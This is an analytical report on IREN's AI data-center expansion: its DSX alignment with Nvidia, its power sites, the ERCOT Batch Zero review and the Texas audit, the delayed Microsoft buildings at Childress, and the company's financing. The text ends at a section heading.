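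As a miner, IREN switched off machines at Childress when Texas power was expensive. Flex would do something similar with GPUs, slowing or postponing only the jobs that can wait. Nvidia claims that this flexibility could free 100 gigawatts of unused capacity on the grid. IREN could contribute only as far as its customers allowed, because they pay for GPUs that are available around the clock.

### What "DSX-aligned" commits IREN to

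The joint release, IREN's results release and Nvidia's product page all use the term "DSX-aligned" without defining it. A Siemens brochure gives some idea of its meaning. It describes a Vera Rubin data-center design that Siemens developed with Nvidia and two other companies and calls "DSX VR-aligned". The design lets operators add power and cooling in large blocks that match the units in which they install Nvidia's racks. In this usage, "aligned" means that the design fits Nvidia's hardware and does not imply that anyone has inspected the finished site.

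The companies chose a vaguer word for the 5 gigawatts, though they could have used one of Nvidia's stricter labels. Nvidia calls products DSX Ready if they meet its requirements for their category, and its partner program has a category for data centers "built to NVIDIA Reference Design standards".

Nvidia wrote in its March release that builders using DSX can "deploy as many components as they need". IREN could use the reference design for cooling and run the site with its own software, or do the reverse, and reasonably call either site aligned with DSX. Tom's Hardware counted the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, among the sites based on DSX, although its developers had started building it well before Nvidia unveiled the platform. If that campus qualifies, a builder doesn't have to follow the published design from the start for a site to count as based on DSX.

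Nvidia's purchase right doesn't appear to make the requirement stricter. When Daniel Roberts explained that the right vests as IREN deploys GPUs, he did not mention a condition on building design.

Nvidia probably has more control over the 60 megawatts it is renting at Childress. It publishes detailed requirements for cloud partners that supply it with GPU capacity (NVIDIA, 2026), and it issued version 2.2 on 10 April, four weeks before announcing the IREN contract. The requirements build on Nvidia's hardware reference design and cover both the services and how partners run them. Nvidia also expects partners to offer the same services to everyone rather than build a special version for Nvidia. If these requirements apply to the Childress contract, IREN should be able to sell other customers the managed service it develops there.

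### What each company gains, and IREN's dependence on Nvidia

An operator that follows the reference design will probably buy more than GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks and groups of 40 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. These systems use five types of rack and seven kinds of Nvidia chip, including general-purpose processors and networking chips that the operator could otherwise buy from a competitor. MaxLPS also lets Nvidia sell more GPUs to a site with limited power.

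Nvidia benefits from faster construction too. Customers have little reason to accept GPUs they can't yet run, so a late building can delay Nvidia's sales. Nvidia can also sell a customer its next generation of racks more easily if the customer's hall already has the power feeds and coolant pipes for the previous one.

IREN mainly gains experience it lacks. It has converted many mining halls but is still building its first large liquid-cooled ones, and a tested design reduces the risk of expensive mistakes. It can also reuse one plan at several sites and buy equipment that manufacturers have already adapted to Nvidia's systems. Advance knowledge of Nvidia's plans may be even more valuable. A building can outlast several generations of GPUs, so IREN has to choose pipes and power feeds for machines that Nvidia hasn't released yet.

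In return, IREN gives up some freedom to use other chips. Most of a site would still suit them, including the land, grid connection, substation and building shell, but the equipment nearest the racks would be harder to reuse. Racks from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in GPUs, can differ in size, weight, power supply and cooling, so IREN might have to rebuild parts of a hall to install them.

A large enough discount could still make switching worthwhile. At the Dell price of about $27 million per megawatt, equipment that did the same work for 10% less would save about $2.7 million per megawatt. IREN would save money overall if it could refit the hall for less than that. The best time to switch would be when a customer's contract ended and the old GPUs were due for replacement.

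The joint release does not require IREN to buy only from Nvidia. In September 2025, IREN ordered about 1,100 AMD GPUs along with more than 11,000 from Nvidia. Those machines were air-cooled, which makes them easier to mix in one hall than complete liquid-cooled racks.

IREN probably depends on Nvidia more because of its customers than because of the DSX design. Many AI developers have written their software for Nvidia's GPUs and would need time to adapt it to another company's chips. IREN also prefers to sign customers before it buys hardware, so customers have a large say in which chips it orders. Even if IREN designed every building itself, it would still buy mostly from Nvidia.

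### Sweetwater and Switch's campus in Georgia

The joint release gives no rack count, opening date or list of DSX components for the 2-gigawatt Sweetwater campus, the planned DSX flagship. IREN's three large GPU orders between November 2025 and May 2026, worth about $10.9 billion in total, were for Childress and Mackenzie. This suggests that the plans for Sweetwater were at an early stage when Nvidia and IREN issued the release.

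Switch, an American data-center operator, has a Georgia campus of the same size, which Tom's Hardware listed in 2025 as based on DSX. Nvidia has since described Switch's use of the platform in more detail than IREN's. Switch is building digital twins to the specifications of the Rubin reference design and updating them with live readings from its equipment. It is also using DSX to develop its own operating system, LDC EVO, so it isn't relying only on Nvidia's software to run its sites.

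IREN could take a similar approach at Sweetwater, using Nvidia's plans for the building and Mirantis's software for the cloud service. IREN's flagship status isn't exclusive, since Nvidia also promotes a DSX site in West Virginia, where the neocloud Nscale and the equipment maker Caterpillar are planning several gigawatts.

### The GPUs and money that 5 gigawatts would take

At the 3.2 kilowatts per GPU of IREN's 2026 plan, 5 gigawatts would hold about 1.6 million GPUs:

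5,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 3.2 kilowatts = 1,562,500 GPUs

If every hall were like Microsoft's, the total would be about 1.3 million GPUs. If MaxLPS added the full 40% to IREN's average, it would be about 2.2 million. Later generations will probably use more power per GPU, which would lower the count. The cost would not necessarily fall, since each GPU would do more work and sell for more.

IREN's orders allow three estimates of equipment costs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a broader estimate in August 2025, telling analysts that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products.

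| Basis for the estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 5 gigawatts | Nvidia's $2.1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's order for Microsoft, November 2025 | $19 billion | $97 billion | 2.2% |
| IREN's order for Mackenzie and Childress, March 2026 | $22 billion | $109 billion | 1.9% |
| IREN's order for Nvidia's contract, May 2026 | $27 billion | $133 billion | 1.6% |
| Huang's estimate, including the buildings | $50–60 billion | $250–300 billion | 0.7–0.8% |

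The first three rows cover computers and related equipment but not buildings, and their per-gigawatt figures use gross power. The Microsoft order is cheapest per gigawatt mainly because its liquid-cooled halls hold fewer GPUs per megawatt. That order cost $29 billion per gigawatt of IT load, which is closer to Huang's $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Most of IREN's later capacity will be liquid-cooled, so the Microsoft order is the closest match for the future halls, but its prices predate the hardware shortages of 2026.

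On any of these estimates, Nvidia's purchase right would pay for very little of the 5 gigawatts. At the May price, the full $2.1 billion would buy the equipment for 79 megawatts, only slightly more than the capacity of the halls Nvidia is renting.

The plan is also far larger relative to IREN than to Nvidia. The $133 billion for equipment is less than four months of Nvidia's revenue at its latest pace. IREN invested $5.1 billion from July to September 2026, according to Quartr. At that rate, it would take about six and a half years to spend $133 billion, even if none of the money went on buildings. By then, the five-year contracts for the first GPUs would have ended, and those GPUs might need replacing.

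IREN had probably completed 2–3% of the 5 gigawatts by November 2026, since the estimated 37,000 GPUs running at that point would need roughly 120 megawatts at the planned ratio. Meeting its target of 0.8 gigawatts of IT load by the end of 2027 would bring it to 1–1.2 gigawatts of gross power, or 20–24% of the total.

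## Where IREN's 5 gigawatts of power would come from

IREN's 5 gigawatts come from sites in Texas, Oklahoma, British Columbia and Spain. In late 2026 IREN had GPUs running only at Childress and in British Columbia, which together have 910 megawatts, or 18% of the total. The largest site, Sweetwater in West Texas, has 2 gigawatts and a live substation but no finished data halls. In early December the Texas grid operator had not yet confirmed the site's place in a study of large new electricity users.

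### The sites

All the power figures are gross.

| Site | Gross power | Grid connection | State in late 2026 | Planned use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childress, Texas | 750 MW | 2023 | First of four Microsoft halls running, the rest in testing or construction | Microsoft, Nvidia and other AI customers |
| Sweetwater 1, Texas | 1,400 MW | Spring 2026 | Substation live, 300 MW of halls under construction | AI cloud from the end of 2027 |
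| Sweetwater 2, Texas | 600 MW | Planned for late 2027 | In development | AI cloud from 2028 |
| Kiowa, Oklahoma | 1,600 MW | Planned, with halls from 2028 | In development | AI cloud from 2028 |
| Mackenzie, Prince George and Canal Flats, British Columbia | 160 MW | From 2019 | GPUs running, more on the way | AI cloud, with new liquid-cooled systems in 2027 |
| Spain | 490 MW | Planned | In development | AI data centers for Europe |
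| **Total** | **5,000 MW** | | | |

The total is exactly 5 gigawatts if the three Canadian sites are counted at IREN's figure of 160 megawatts. Statementdog's *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the February 2026 earnings call, gives 4.5 gigawatts after the addition of Kiowa, and the Spanish sites make up the difference. But when IREN described its 5 gigawatts as "secured power" on 7 May, it had not yet completed its purchase of the Spanish company, which held nearly a tenth of the total.

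IREN's May target of 1,210 megawatts for 2027 is the sum of all of Childress, all of British Columbia and the first 300 megawatts at Sweetwater. Meeting it would use up IREN's older sites by the end of 2027, so the other 3,790 megawatts of the 5 gigawatts would have to come from Sweetwater, Kiowa and Spain. If IREN kept adding 730 megawatts a year, as it planned to do in 2027, that would take until early 2033.

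The power connection at Childress is too small for IREN to keep all its old mining halls there at full power once the new halls for Microsoft are running. In February, IREN had 810 megawatts of existing data centers, about 650 of them at Childress. Together with the 300 megawatts of new halls for Microsoft, the Childress halls would need about 950 megawatts, 200 more than the connection provides.

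IREN acquired the Spanish sites by buying Ingenostrum, which trades as Nostrum Group. It announced the purchase by May and had completed it by 27 August. Besides the 490 megawatts, IREN gained a European team and more than a gigawatt of earlier projects, which it doesn't count in the 5 gigawatts. In October it formed IREN Europe and obtained a civil works license for a planned 300-megawatt data center, according to *IREN (NASDAQ: IREN) Stock Jumps 4% After Securing 300MW Spanish AI Data Center License* (Prior, 2026). If that project is part of the 490 megawatts, it makes up about 60% of that capacity. Civil works are usually earthworks, roads and foundations, so the site is probably years behind Childress.

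In May, IREN described its Australian projects as "advancing toward connection agreement", which means it had not signed one. In the highlights of its August results, IREN listed Bundey, in Australia, among the places where development was progressing, and described its portfolio as "more than 5" gigawatts, up from 5. The highlights give no capacity for Bundey and report no signed agreement.

### What "secured power" means

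IREN adds a project to its announced portfolio only after signing a grid connection agreement, as IREN (2026) explained in its 8 September statement on Sweetwater. Such an agreement is a contract with the company that owns the local power lines. That company typically agrees to connect the site up to a maximum load, and the developer agrees to pay for the connection, provide financial guarantees and meet technical rules. The developer needs a separate contract to buy electricity and separate permits to build.

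IREN called its grid connection agreement for Sweetwater 2 "binding", according to TipRanks' *IREN signs 600MW grid connection agreement for Sweetwater 2*. The agreement committed IREN to $4.1 million in non-refundable costs and $26.9 million in refundable deposits over 12 months. The total is about $52,000 per megawatt, or 0.2% of what IREN is paying Dell per megawatt for the computers Nvidia will rent. If IREN gave up the site and recovered its deposits, it would lose $4.1 million plus whatever it had spent on land and engineering. A developer can hold a connection agreement cheaply, so having one is weak evidence that it will build.

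The agreement can still save years of waiting, but it doesn't guarantee delivery. IREN warns in its filings that power at "secured sites" could be "materially less than initially expected, available too late, delayed" or unavailable. It attributes this risk to grid operators, regulators, governments and local communities, none of which it controls.

### From a grid agreement to a running GPU at Sweetwater

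Once a developer has signed, it tells the line company to start work and orders its own electrical equipment. Large transformers often take the longest. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, has a category for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. The developer also needs local permits and a contractor for the substation.

IREN (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that it had completed this stage at Sweetwater 1 by connecting the 1,400-megawatt substation to the grid, a step engineers call energization. It had moved its target up from late 2026 to April. Energization makes power available at the edge of the site, but Sweetwater had no data halls to use it, and IREN expected to draw more only as it completed them.

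The first halls will have 300 megawatts of gross power. If the ratio is the same as in the Microsoft halls at Childress, about 200 megawatts of that would reach the computers. Contractors have to put up the buildings, run cables from the substation, and install backup power and liquid cooling. They then test each system separately and the whole hall together, often using electric heaters to imitate the servers' heat. IREN can commission the GPUs and the network and hand the cluster to a customer only after these tests.

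IREN aims to deliver these halls in the last quarter of 2027, 17 to 20 months after it announced that the substation was live. The halls would use 21% of Sweetwater 1's connection. The remaining 1,100 megawatts there and the 600 at Sweetwater 2 are for later phases, which IREN expects to bring into use from 2028. Sweetwater 1 covers 1,700 acres and Sweetwater 2 another 500, according to w.media's *IREN granted conditional Base Load status for 2 GW Texas campus* (2026). IREN has been designing a direct fiber link between the two sites, which would make it easier to run them as one campus.

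IREN's plans for Sweetwater have also changed. When it signed the agreement for the second site, its next steps included colocation contracts, under which customers rent space and power for their own computers. By 2026 it planned mainly to rent out GPUs there, which brings in far more revenue per megawatt but requires IREN to buy the GPUs.

### ERCOT's Batch Zero study

A grid operator can study new factories and data centers one at a time when few apply, but when hundreds apply at once, the result for each project depends on which others go ahead. Texas therefore decided to study large projects together. The state's Public Utility Commission approved the rules on 18 June 2026 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). The first round, called Batch Zero, is a one-time study of users that want at least 75 megawatts.

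ERCOT sorts applicants into three groups. It includes Base Load projects in the grid it is planning for, tests whether that grid can also serve Studied Load projects, and leaves the rest for a later round. Suppose the lines into a region can carry another 1,000 megawatts. If a 600-megawatt campus counts as Base Load, ERCOT assumes it will use all 600 and checks whether the Studied Load projects fit into the other 400. The Energy Mag's *IREN’s 2GW Sweetwater Hub Gets Conditional ERCOT Base Load Status* describes Base Load as a category for projects that ERCOT considers already sufficiently studied.

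In February, IREN's managers said they expected both Sweetwater sites to enter Batch Zero. On 8 September, the company announced that ERCOT had conditionally included the sites' full 2 gigawatts as Base Load. Some of IREN's unannounced projects also entered the study, but IREN did not say in which group.

ERCOT explained what "conditionally" means in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). A project may still have to pass a verification, correct its technical data or obtain an exception from the commission, and ERCOT may disqualify it if it doesn't. ERCOT applies these conditions to projects throughout the batch, so IREN's wording doesn't indicate a particular problem at Sweetwater.

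### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any proceed. Developers must disclose who owns and finances them, how much water they need and how they affect nearby communities. Those that refuse could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026).

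ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero. It also stopped approving new power connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT (2026) counted 17 such projects in its presentation to the commission on 20 August, with 6.6 gigawatts of eventual demand, that needed only this last approval to start in 2026. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reported that the research firm BNEF had a much larger estimate of the demand that could be delayed, and that BNEF warned the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion.

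One of ERCOT's two reviews checks whether projects meet the rules for Batch Zero. Depending on how a project qualified, ERCOT may want proof that the developer controls the land, has ordered equipment with long delivery times, has hired contractors and has given the transmission company financial security. It may also ask for a binding contract with whoever will use the electricity. IREN should find that easier than a landlord would, because it runs its own GPUs, so it uses the electricity itself and doesn't need a tenant.

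The other review covers community impact and extends to data centers of 25 megawatts or more. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 of them (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Abbott orders the audit and ERCOT pauses Batch Zero |
| 3 September 2026 | ERCOT issues conditional classifications, almost four weeks late |
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT's two audit reports due |
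| 17 December 2026 | Commission meeting on the reports |
| 9 April 2027 | Batch Zero study results due |
| 1 June 2027 | Final plan for the necessary power lines due |

Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) gives the last date, which covers projects that have signed acceptable connection agreements by then. In August ERCOT kept the April deadline but warned that it did not yet know how the audit would affect that deadline.

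The next governor's term begins in January 2027, after the commission's meeting and before the study results. Abbott started the audit by directive, so the incoming governor could ask for further checks or relax the existing ones without a new law.

### How much of Sweetwater is at risk

IREN's announcement describes the status of both Sweetwater sites as conditional, so formally all 2 gigawatts, or 40% of the 5 gigawatts, are exposed to ERCOT's audit. In practice, only the 600 megawatts at Sweetwater 2 may be exposed, because ERCOT is verifying projects that have "yet to energize" and IREN energized Sweetwater 1 three months before the audit began.

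ERCOT may not see Sweetwater 1 this way, because a live substation with no finished data halls is hard to classify. In September ERCOT rejected some developers' claims that their projects belonged in the energized category, but offered them a chance to qualify another way. It didn't name the developers. Sweetwater 1 still has better evidence that it is real than most projects do, including a working substation and data halls under construction.

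The pause alone should do IREN little harm if it ends on schedule. IREN doesn't plan to deliver halls at Sweetwater until the end of 2027, and it gave other reasons for the delay to its 2026 revenue target. Sweetwater 2 has a tighter schedule. Before a large user can draw power, ERCOT has to include it in a quarterly check of the grid's stability. The check with a 1 August 2026 deadline covers projects due to start in early 2027, and the November check covers the following quarter. If that pattern holds, Sweetwater 2 would need to be ready by the 1 May 2027 deadline in order to start in late 2027. That would give IREN almost five months after ERCOT's December report to resolve any problems.

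If ERCOT moved Sweetwater 2 to Studied Load, IREN would have to wait for the April results to learn how much power the grid could supply and when. If ERCOT disqualified the site, IREN would probably have to wait for a later round. Neither outcome would affect IREN's 2027 target, which includes no power from Sweetwater 2. Losing the first phase of Sweetwater 1 would be more serious, because it would cut the planned 1,210 megawatts by a quarter.

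Despite Sweetwater's size, Nvidia's purchase right could vest in full without it if IREN built all of Kiowa. Full vesting requires 600,000 GPUs, which would use roughly 1.9 to 2.3 gigawatts, and IREN's sites other than Sweetwater have 3 gigawatts. Without Sweetwater and Kiowa, IREN would have only 1.4 gigawatts, so it needs at least one of its two largest projects to go ahead. Kiowa is at an earlier stage than Sweetwater.

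### Power bills, reliability and water

The most specific objection to Sweetwater is that other customers could pay, through their bills, for grid equipment that IREN doesn't use. Raman (2026) argues in *Texas Greenlights 2GW Data Center Without Naming the Grid's Cost*, on the advocacy site PowerSov, that line companies may build for all 2 gigawatts while IREN uses only a small part. The substation is sized for 1,400 megawatts and the halls under construction for 300, so much of the capacity could go unused, at least for a few years.

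Raman's article wrongly treats the connection agreements as still to come, citing IREN's remark that it would announce projects after signing them. IREN was referring to its other projects in Batch Zero. IREN described the Sweetwater 2 agreement as binding, and Sweetwater 1 already has a live connection.

The concern about cost doesn't depend on that mistake. Raman proposes that Texas require security of $1.5 million per megawatt, as in a Virginia model. For Sweetwater 2 that would be $900 million. IREN's refundable deposits for the site were $26.9 million, or 3% of that, though it may have provided more security since. Raman also wants large users to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. If IREN reserved all of Sweetwater 1 from the start, it would have to pay for 1,190 megawatts while its first halls could use only 300. The minimum payment would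 protect other customers and give developers a strong reason not to reserve power years before they need it.

Batch Zero's rules address part of this objection. They can require a developer to contribute to the cost of its connection and provide financial security, and the audit includes checking with the line company that the developer has done so. But the direct connection is only part of the cost. New long-distance lines can serve many customers at once, so it is harder to decide how much of their cost one data center should pay.

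Large data centers can also make a grid less stable. If a brief fault on a power line caused Sweetwater 1 to switch to its batteries at full load, the grid would lose 1,400 megawatts of demand almost instantly, and ERCOT would have to cut generation just as fast. ERCOT therefore requires a computer model of how each large site behaves during a fault. By 20 August it had reviewed 290 models and found about 18% acceptable on the first attempt. Developers have 24 days to correct a faulty model before they risk removal from the batch. IREN's listed business risks include that it may be required to stay connected through faults and to reduce its demand when power is short.

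Between May and August, IREN also added water restrictions and opposition from "community or public interest advocacy" to its list of risks. IREN doesn't tie these general warnings to a dispute at any site. Sweetwater's water needs depend mainly on how its cooling system gets rid of heat. The liquid that cools the chips usually circulates in a closed loop and needs little replacement, but cooling that loop by evaporation could use a great deal of water in a dry region. In its September statement on Sweetwater, IREN promises to keep coordinating with regulators and local communities, but gives no figure for water use and no limit on what other customers might pay.

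## The Microsoft contract at Childress as a test of delivery

IREN plans to finish its first halls at Sweetwater at the end of 2027. Its largest contract, at Childress, is the best evidence of whether it will meet that date. In November 2025 IREN agreed to supply Microsoft with GPUs in four new buildings during 2026. It handed over the first in August 2026, and in November it postponed the other three to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. IREN blames a change Microsoft requested, but at least one of the buildings would probably have been late anyway.

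### The $9.7 billion contract

IREN signed the contract on 2 November 2025. Microsoft will pay about $9.7 billion over an average of five years, making it IREN's largest customer, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025). The contract covers four buildings at Childress, Horizon 1 to 4. Each has 50 megawatts of IT load and room for roughly 19,000 GB300s, the liquid-cooled Blackwell GPUs that Microsoft is renting.

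Microsoft pays 20% of each building's contract value before the delivery date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, put the total prepayment at $1.93 billion, a third of the $5.8 billion that IREN agreed to pay Dell for the GPUs and related equipment. Microsoft gets this money back as credits against its rent after the second year. For one building, worth about $2.4 billion over five years, Microsoft would pay $485 million in advance, then about $40 million a month for two years, then about $27 million a month for three years after the credits are applied. IREN gets cash when it most needs it, but its monthly income from Microsoft later falls by a third.

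The contract doesn't quite pay for everything IREN is building to fulfill it. IREN expected to keep 85% of the revenue after power, repairs and other direct costs, or about $8.2 billion over five years. After paying for the GPUs, it would have $2.4 billion left. But IREN budgeted $14–16 million per megawatt of IT load for the buildings, or $2.8–3.2 billion in total, and it also has to cover interest and head-office costs. Its profit therefore depends on renting out the buildings, and perhaps the old GPUs, after Microsoft's term ends. That is a reasonable plan for buildings that should last for decades, but it leaves little room for extra costs.

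The building budget includes $400 million, or $2 million per megawatt, to speed up the work so that IREN could deliver all 200 megawatts in 2026.

### Targets and deliveries

| Date | IREN's target | Buildings handed over |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | All four Horizons, in stages during 2026 | None |
| February 2026 | Dell to deliver the GPUs in four batches during 2026, starting in March | None |
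| May 2026 | $3.7 billion of ARR by the end of 2026, including $1.9 billion from all four Horizons | None |
| August 2026 | Horizons 2, 3 and 4 between October and December | Horizon 1 |
| November 2026 | More than $4 billion of ARR in January 2027, possibly the end of February | Horizon 1 |

For a year, IREN kept the end of 2026 as its target, then moved it with eight weeks left. In a note to its results, IREN warned that the May target assumed "on time delivery and commissioning of GPUs".

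The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reported the handover of Horizon 1 on 17 August. Daniel Roberts said in November that IREN had taken about 14 months to go from first groundwork to a working cluster. He compared this with an industry average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt data center without GPUs, a figure from the property company JLL. IREN was fast, but it built on a site that already had power and staff. Counting back 14 months from August puts the start of work around June 2025, five months before Microsoft signed.

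Briefly's *Live*, a page of coverage for IREN's results in November 2025, gave an earlier target for Horizon 1, describing the building as "on schedule for Q4 completion". If that meant the end of 2025, either IREN finished the shell and waited for GPUs, which Dell was not due to start delivering until March, or the building ran late.

IREN left most of the capacity it needed for its year-end target to the last three months of 2026. Its running IT load rose from 41 to 93 megawatts between July and September, according to 金融界, and Horizon 1 accounts for nearly all of the increase. To reach its target of about 300 megawatts, IREN had to add another 207 between October and December, four times as much as in the previous three months. Anthony Lewis had told investors in August that much of this capacity would arrive late in the quarter, according to the *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*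 (2026). Even a small problem could therefore push deliveries into 2027.

### Two explanations for the delay

In its results release of 5 November, IREN blamed suppliers' timing and a customer's design change, but it did not name the customer or give delivery dates for the three remaining buildings. On the call that followed, Roberts said the customer was Microsoft. After accepting Horizon 1, Microsoft had asked IREN to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that all 200 megawatts could serve the newest frontier models.

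A network change can hold up a building that is otherwise finished. A building with 19,000 GPUs has more than 260 racks and many thousands of cables between them. If the customer wants a different layout, technicians have to move or replace cables, change the switch settings and test the cluster again. Roberts said the extra equipment cost was trivial, covering new cables, labor and a different way of doing the work. But the delay could last weeks if the right cables are hard to get.

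The state of Horizon 2 supports this explanation. By early November IREN had finished the building, powered the racks, installed the GPUs and laid the fiber, and Dell was testing the systems. A network change is a plausible reason to hold back a building at that stage.

The Information, an American technology publication, had given a less favorable account earlier that week. Microsoft had just reported that its capital spending from July to September was about $5 billion below its earlier forecast because data-center capacity it had planned to rent was not ready. Microsoft did not name the late suppliers. *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a summary of The Information's report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, says that The Information's sources identified IREN as one of them and said its delay had pushed back spending Microsoft had planned for that quarter. The Information also described IREN as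 under pressure from rising borrowing costs. It is not known how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

One late building could account for a large part of it. Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases, and it records them when they begin. If Microsoft treats the Horizons this way, it would record most of a building's $2.4 billion at once. At least part of the contract appears to be a lease, since IREN reported $65 million of "lease" revenue from AI cloud for July to September, close to the $60 million that Horizon 1 would have earned from mid-August.

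If The Information's sources are right, Microsoft had expected more than Horizon 1 by the end of September, so IREN was behind before the network change could have had much effect. IREN never published a date for each building, and in August it still gave October to December as the timing for the other three. Both explanations could be partly true, since a supplier that is already late has less reason to refuse a customer's request for changes.

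Horizon 4 is the strongest reason to doubt that the network change explains everything. On 5 November its GPUs had not arrived, though Roberts expected them within weeks. Dell was due to start delivering the first batch in March, and IREN handed over Horizon 1 in August, about five months later. Even if IREN needed only half as long for Horizon 4, it would not have finished until around the end of January. The first batch may have arrived later than planned, in which case IREN installs GPUs faster than this estimate assumes. But a December handover would have required IREN to install and test about 19,000 GPUs in little more than a month.

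Investors were reassured only briefly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Cantor Fitzgerald wrote that the quarter "beat expectations on financial metrics but missed on timing expectations". The shares fell another 10% on 10 November as more analysts cut their price targets (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 10% as Analyst Target Cuts Pile Up After Microsoft Delay*).

### What Microsoft can do about a late building

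The contract gives Microsoft two main remedies if IREN misses an agreed delivery date. Microsoft can claim delay credits, which reduce what it owes. It can also end the agreement if IREN still hasn't delivered after a cure period (extra time to fix the problem). Apart from the 20% advance, Microsoft doesn't have to start paying for a building until IREN's service passes a delivery acceptance process.

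The contract also gives IREN some protection. In its November filing, IREN says the 2026 dates are "subject to extension in certain circumstances", and its next quarterly report lists "excluded delays" and force majeure among the contract's provisions. An excluded delay is normally one that doesn't count against the supplier, often because the customer caused it. Force majeure covers events neither side controls, such as a hurricane. A delay caused by Microsoft's own network request could well be excluded, which fits Roberts's statement that IREN would pay no penalties, but one caused by Dell or a cable supplier might not be. IREN therefore has a financial reason to attribute as much of the delay as it can to Microsoft.

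IREN and Microsoft have revised the schedule, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026), so Microsoft appears to have accepted later dates for now. EconoTimes also reported that Microsoft was reviewing projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some it considered risky. In October, Microsoft had abandoned a plan to rent a British data center from Nscale after the site's grid connection was delayed.

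Microsoft has much less reason to leave Childress, where the power is connected and at least two of the buildings are nearly ready for use. It also pays only about $9.7 million a year per megawatt of IT load, while IREN's latest five-year customer agreed to about $22 million. If Microsoft canceled, it would probably have to pay far more for similar capacity elsewhere. IREN could charge a new customer more, but it would probably have to repay Microsoft's advance, and it would have to satisfy the lenders who financed the GPUs relying on Microsoft's credit.

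IREN can therefore afford a short delay. The three buildings should bring in about $121 million a month, so a delay from the end of December to the end of February would postpone roughly $240 million of revenue. IREN would collect that money later if each building's five-year term starts when Microsoft accepts that building. Meanwhile, it would pay about $14 million a month in interest on the GPU loan if it had borrowed the full amount for those buildings. IREN does not seem to expect Microsoft to stop paying for Horizon 1 during the network upgrade, since it expected to record about $250 million of AI revenue from October to December, a quarter of its $1 billion operating ARR.

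### What to expect at Nvidia's halls and Sweetwater

The halls for Nvidia should be easier to finish than the Horizons because IREN is reusing existing air-cooled buildings. But IREN still has to install thousands of GPUs, connect them and pass the customer's tests, the stages that delayed Horizon 2. Nvidia could also ask for late changes, as Microsoft did. Service for Nvidia is due to start in early 2027, when IREN and Dell may still be finishing the Horizons on the same site.

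IREN's other air-cooled halls are a closer comparison. By August, it had finished installing air-cooled GPUs at Prince George and had put GPUs in the first two buildings at Mackenzie. It was also converting halls at Childress, and all the remaining work was due by December. Yet outside Horizon 1, its running IT load grew by only about 2 megawatts from July to September. IREN has shown that it can convert a mining hall, but it has not yet shown that it can convert many at once to a deadline.

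IREN's ARR at the end of December will help show whether the conversions are late too. Horizons 2, 3 and 4 account for about $1.5 billion of the $4 billion target, so IREN should reach about $2.5 billion by then if only Microsoft's buildings are delayed. A figure much closer to November's $1 billion would mean that the air-cooled halls were also late, which would be a more direct warning for the Nvidia contract than anything at the Horizons so far.

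Sweetwater is a harder project. Its first phase should have about 200 megawatts of IT load, as much as all four Horizons together, so the time for all four is a better comparison than Horizon 1's 14 months. IREN will have taken 19 or 20 months from the first groundwork at Horizon 1 to the new date for Horizon 4. Roberts said in late August 2026 that the first building at Sweetwater was going up. If work on it began between May and August, IREN would finish the first phase between December 2027 and April 2028 at the same pace. Its target is the last quarter of 2027.

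IREN has more experience now, and Roberts said it would apply what it learned from Microsoft's network change at its other sites. But Sweetwater has a new design, which has to suit several generations of GPUs and a newer method of powering racks with 800-volt direct current. IREN ordered the GPUs for Microsoft on the day it signed the contract. For 2027, it has deliberately not bought all its GPUs in advance, although Roberts expects Rubin systems to be extremely scarce that year. IREN could therefore finish the halls at Sweetwater on time and still have to wait for GPUs.

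## How IREN is paying for the buildout

IREN still has to buy some of the GPUs it needs for 2027 and raise some of the money for its plans. At the end of September 2026, it expected to spend another $15 billion on buildings, power equipment and GPUs by June 2027. It had funding for $9 billion of that and still needed $6 billion. So far it has raised money through customer prepayments, loans, and sales of convertible notes and new shares.

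### Customer prepayments

IREN will return Microsoft's $1.93 billion advance as credits against the rent, so the advance works like a loan with no stated interest. In November IREN announced a contract with a more generous advance, covering 90% of the GPUs' cost.

The new customer's prepayment covers almost three times as large a share of the GPU cost as Microsoft's, but the two deals are closer when measured against contract value. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the November press release gives Microsoft's advance as a third of the GPU cost, while IREN's filed contract states it as 20% of the contract's value. If GPUs cost $40 million per megawatt of IT load, the new customer prepays $36 million per megawatt, or 33% of the roughly $110 million in rent over five years.

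The customer most likely agreed to this because GPUs were scarce and paying early secured them. But it risked having to recover its money alongside IREN's other creditors if IREN failed before delivering. Even with the advance, IREN would have to find about $15 million for the hall, based on the $14–16 million per megawatt it budgeted for Microsoft's halls, and $4 million for the rest of the GPUs.

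### Why one loan costs 6% and another 9%

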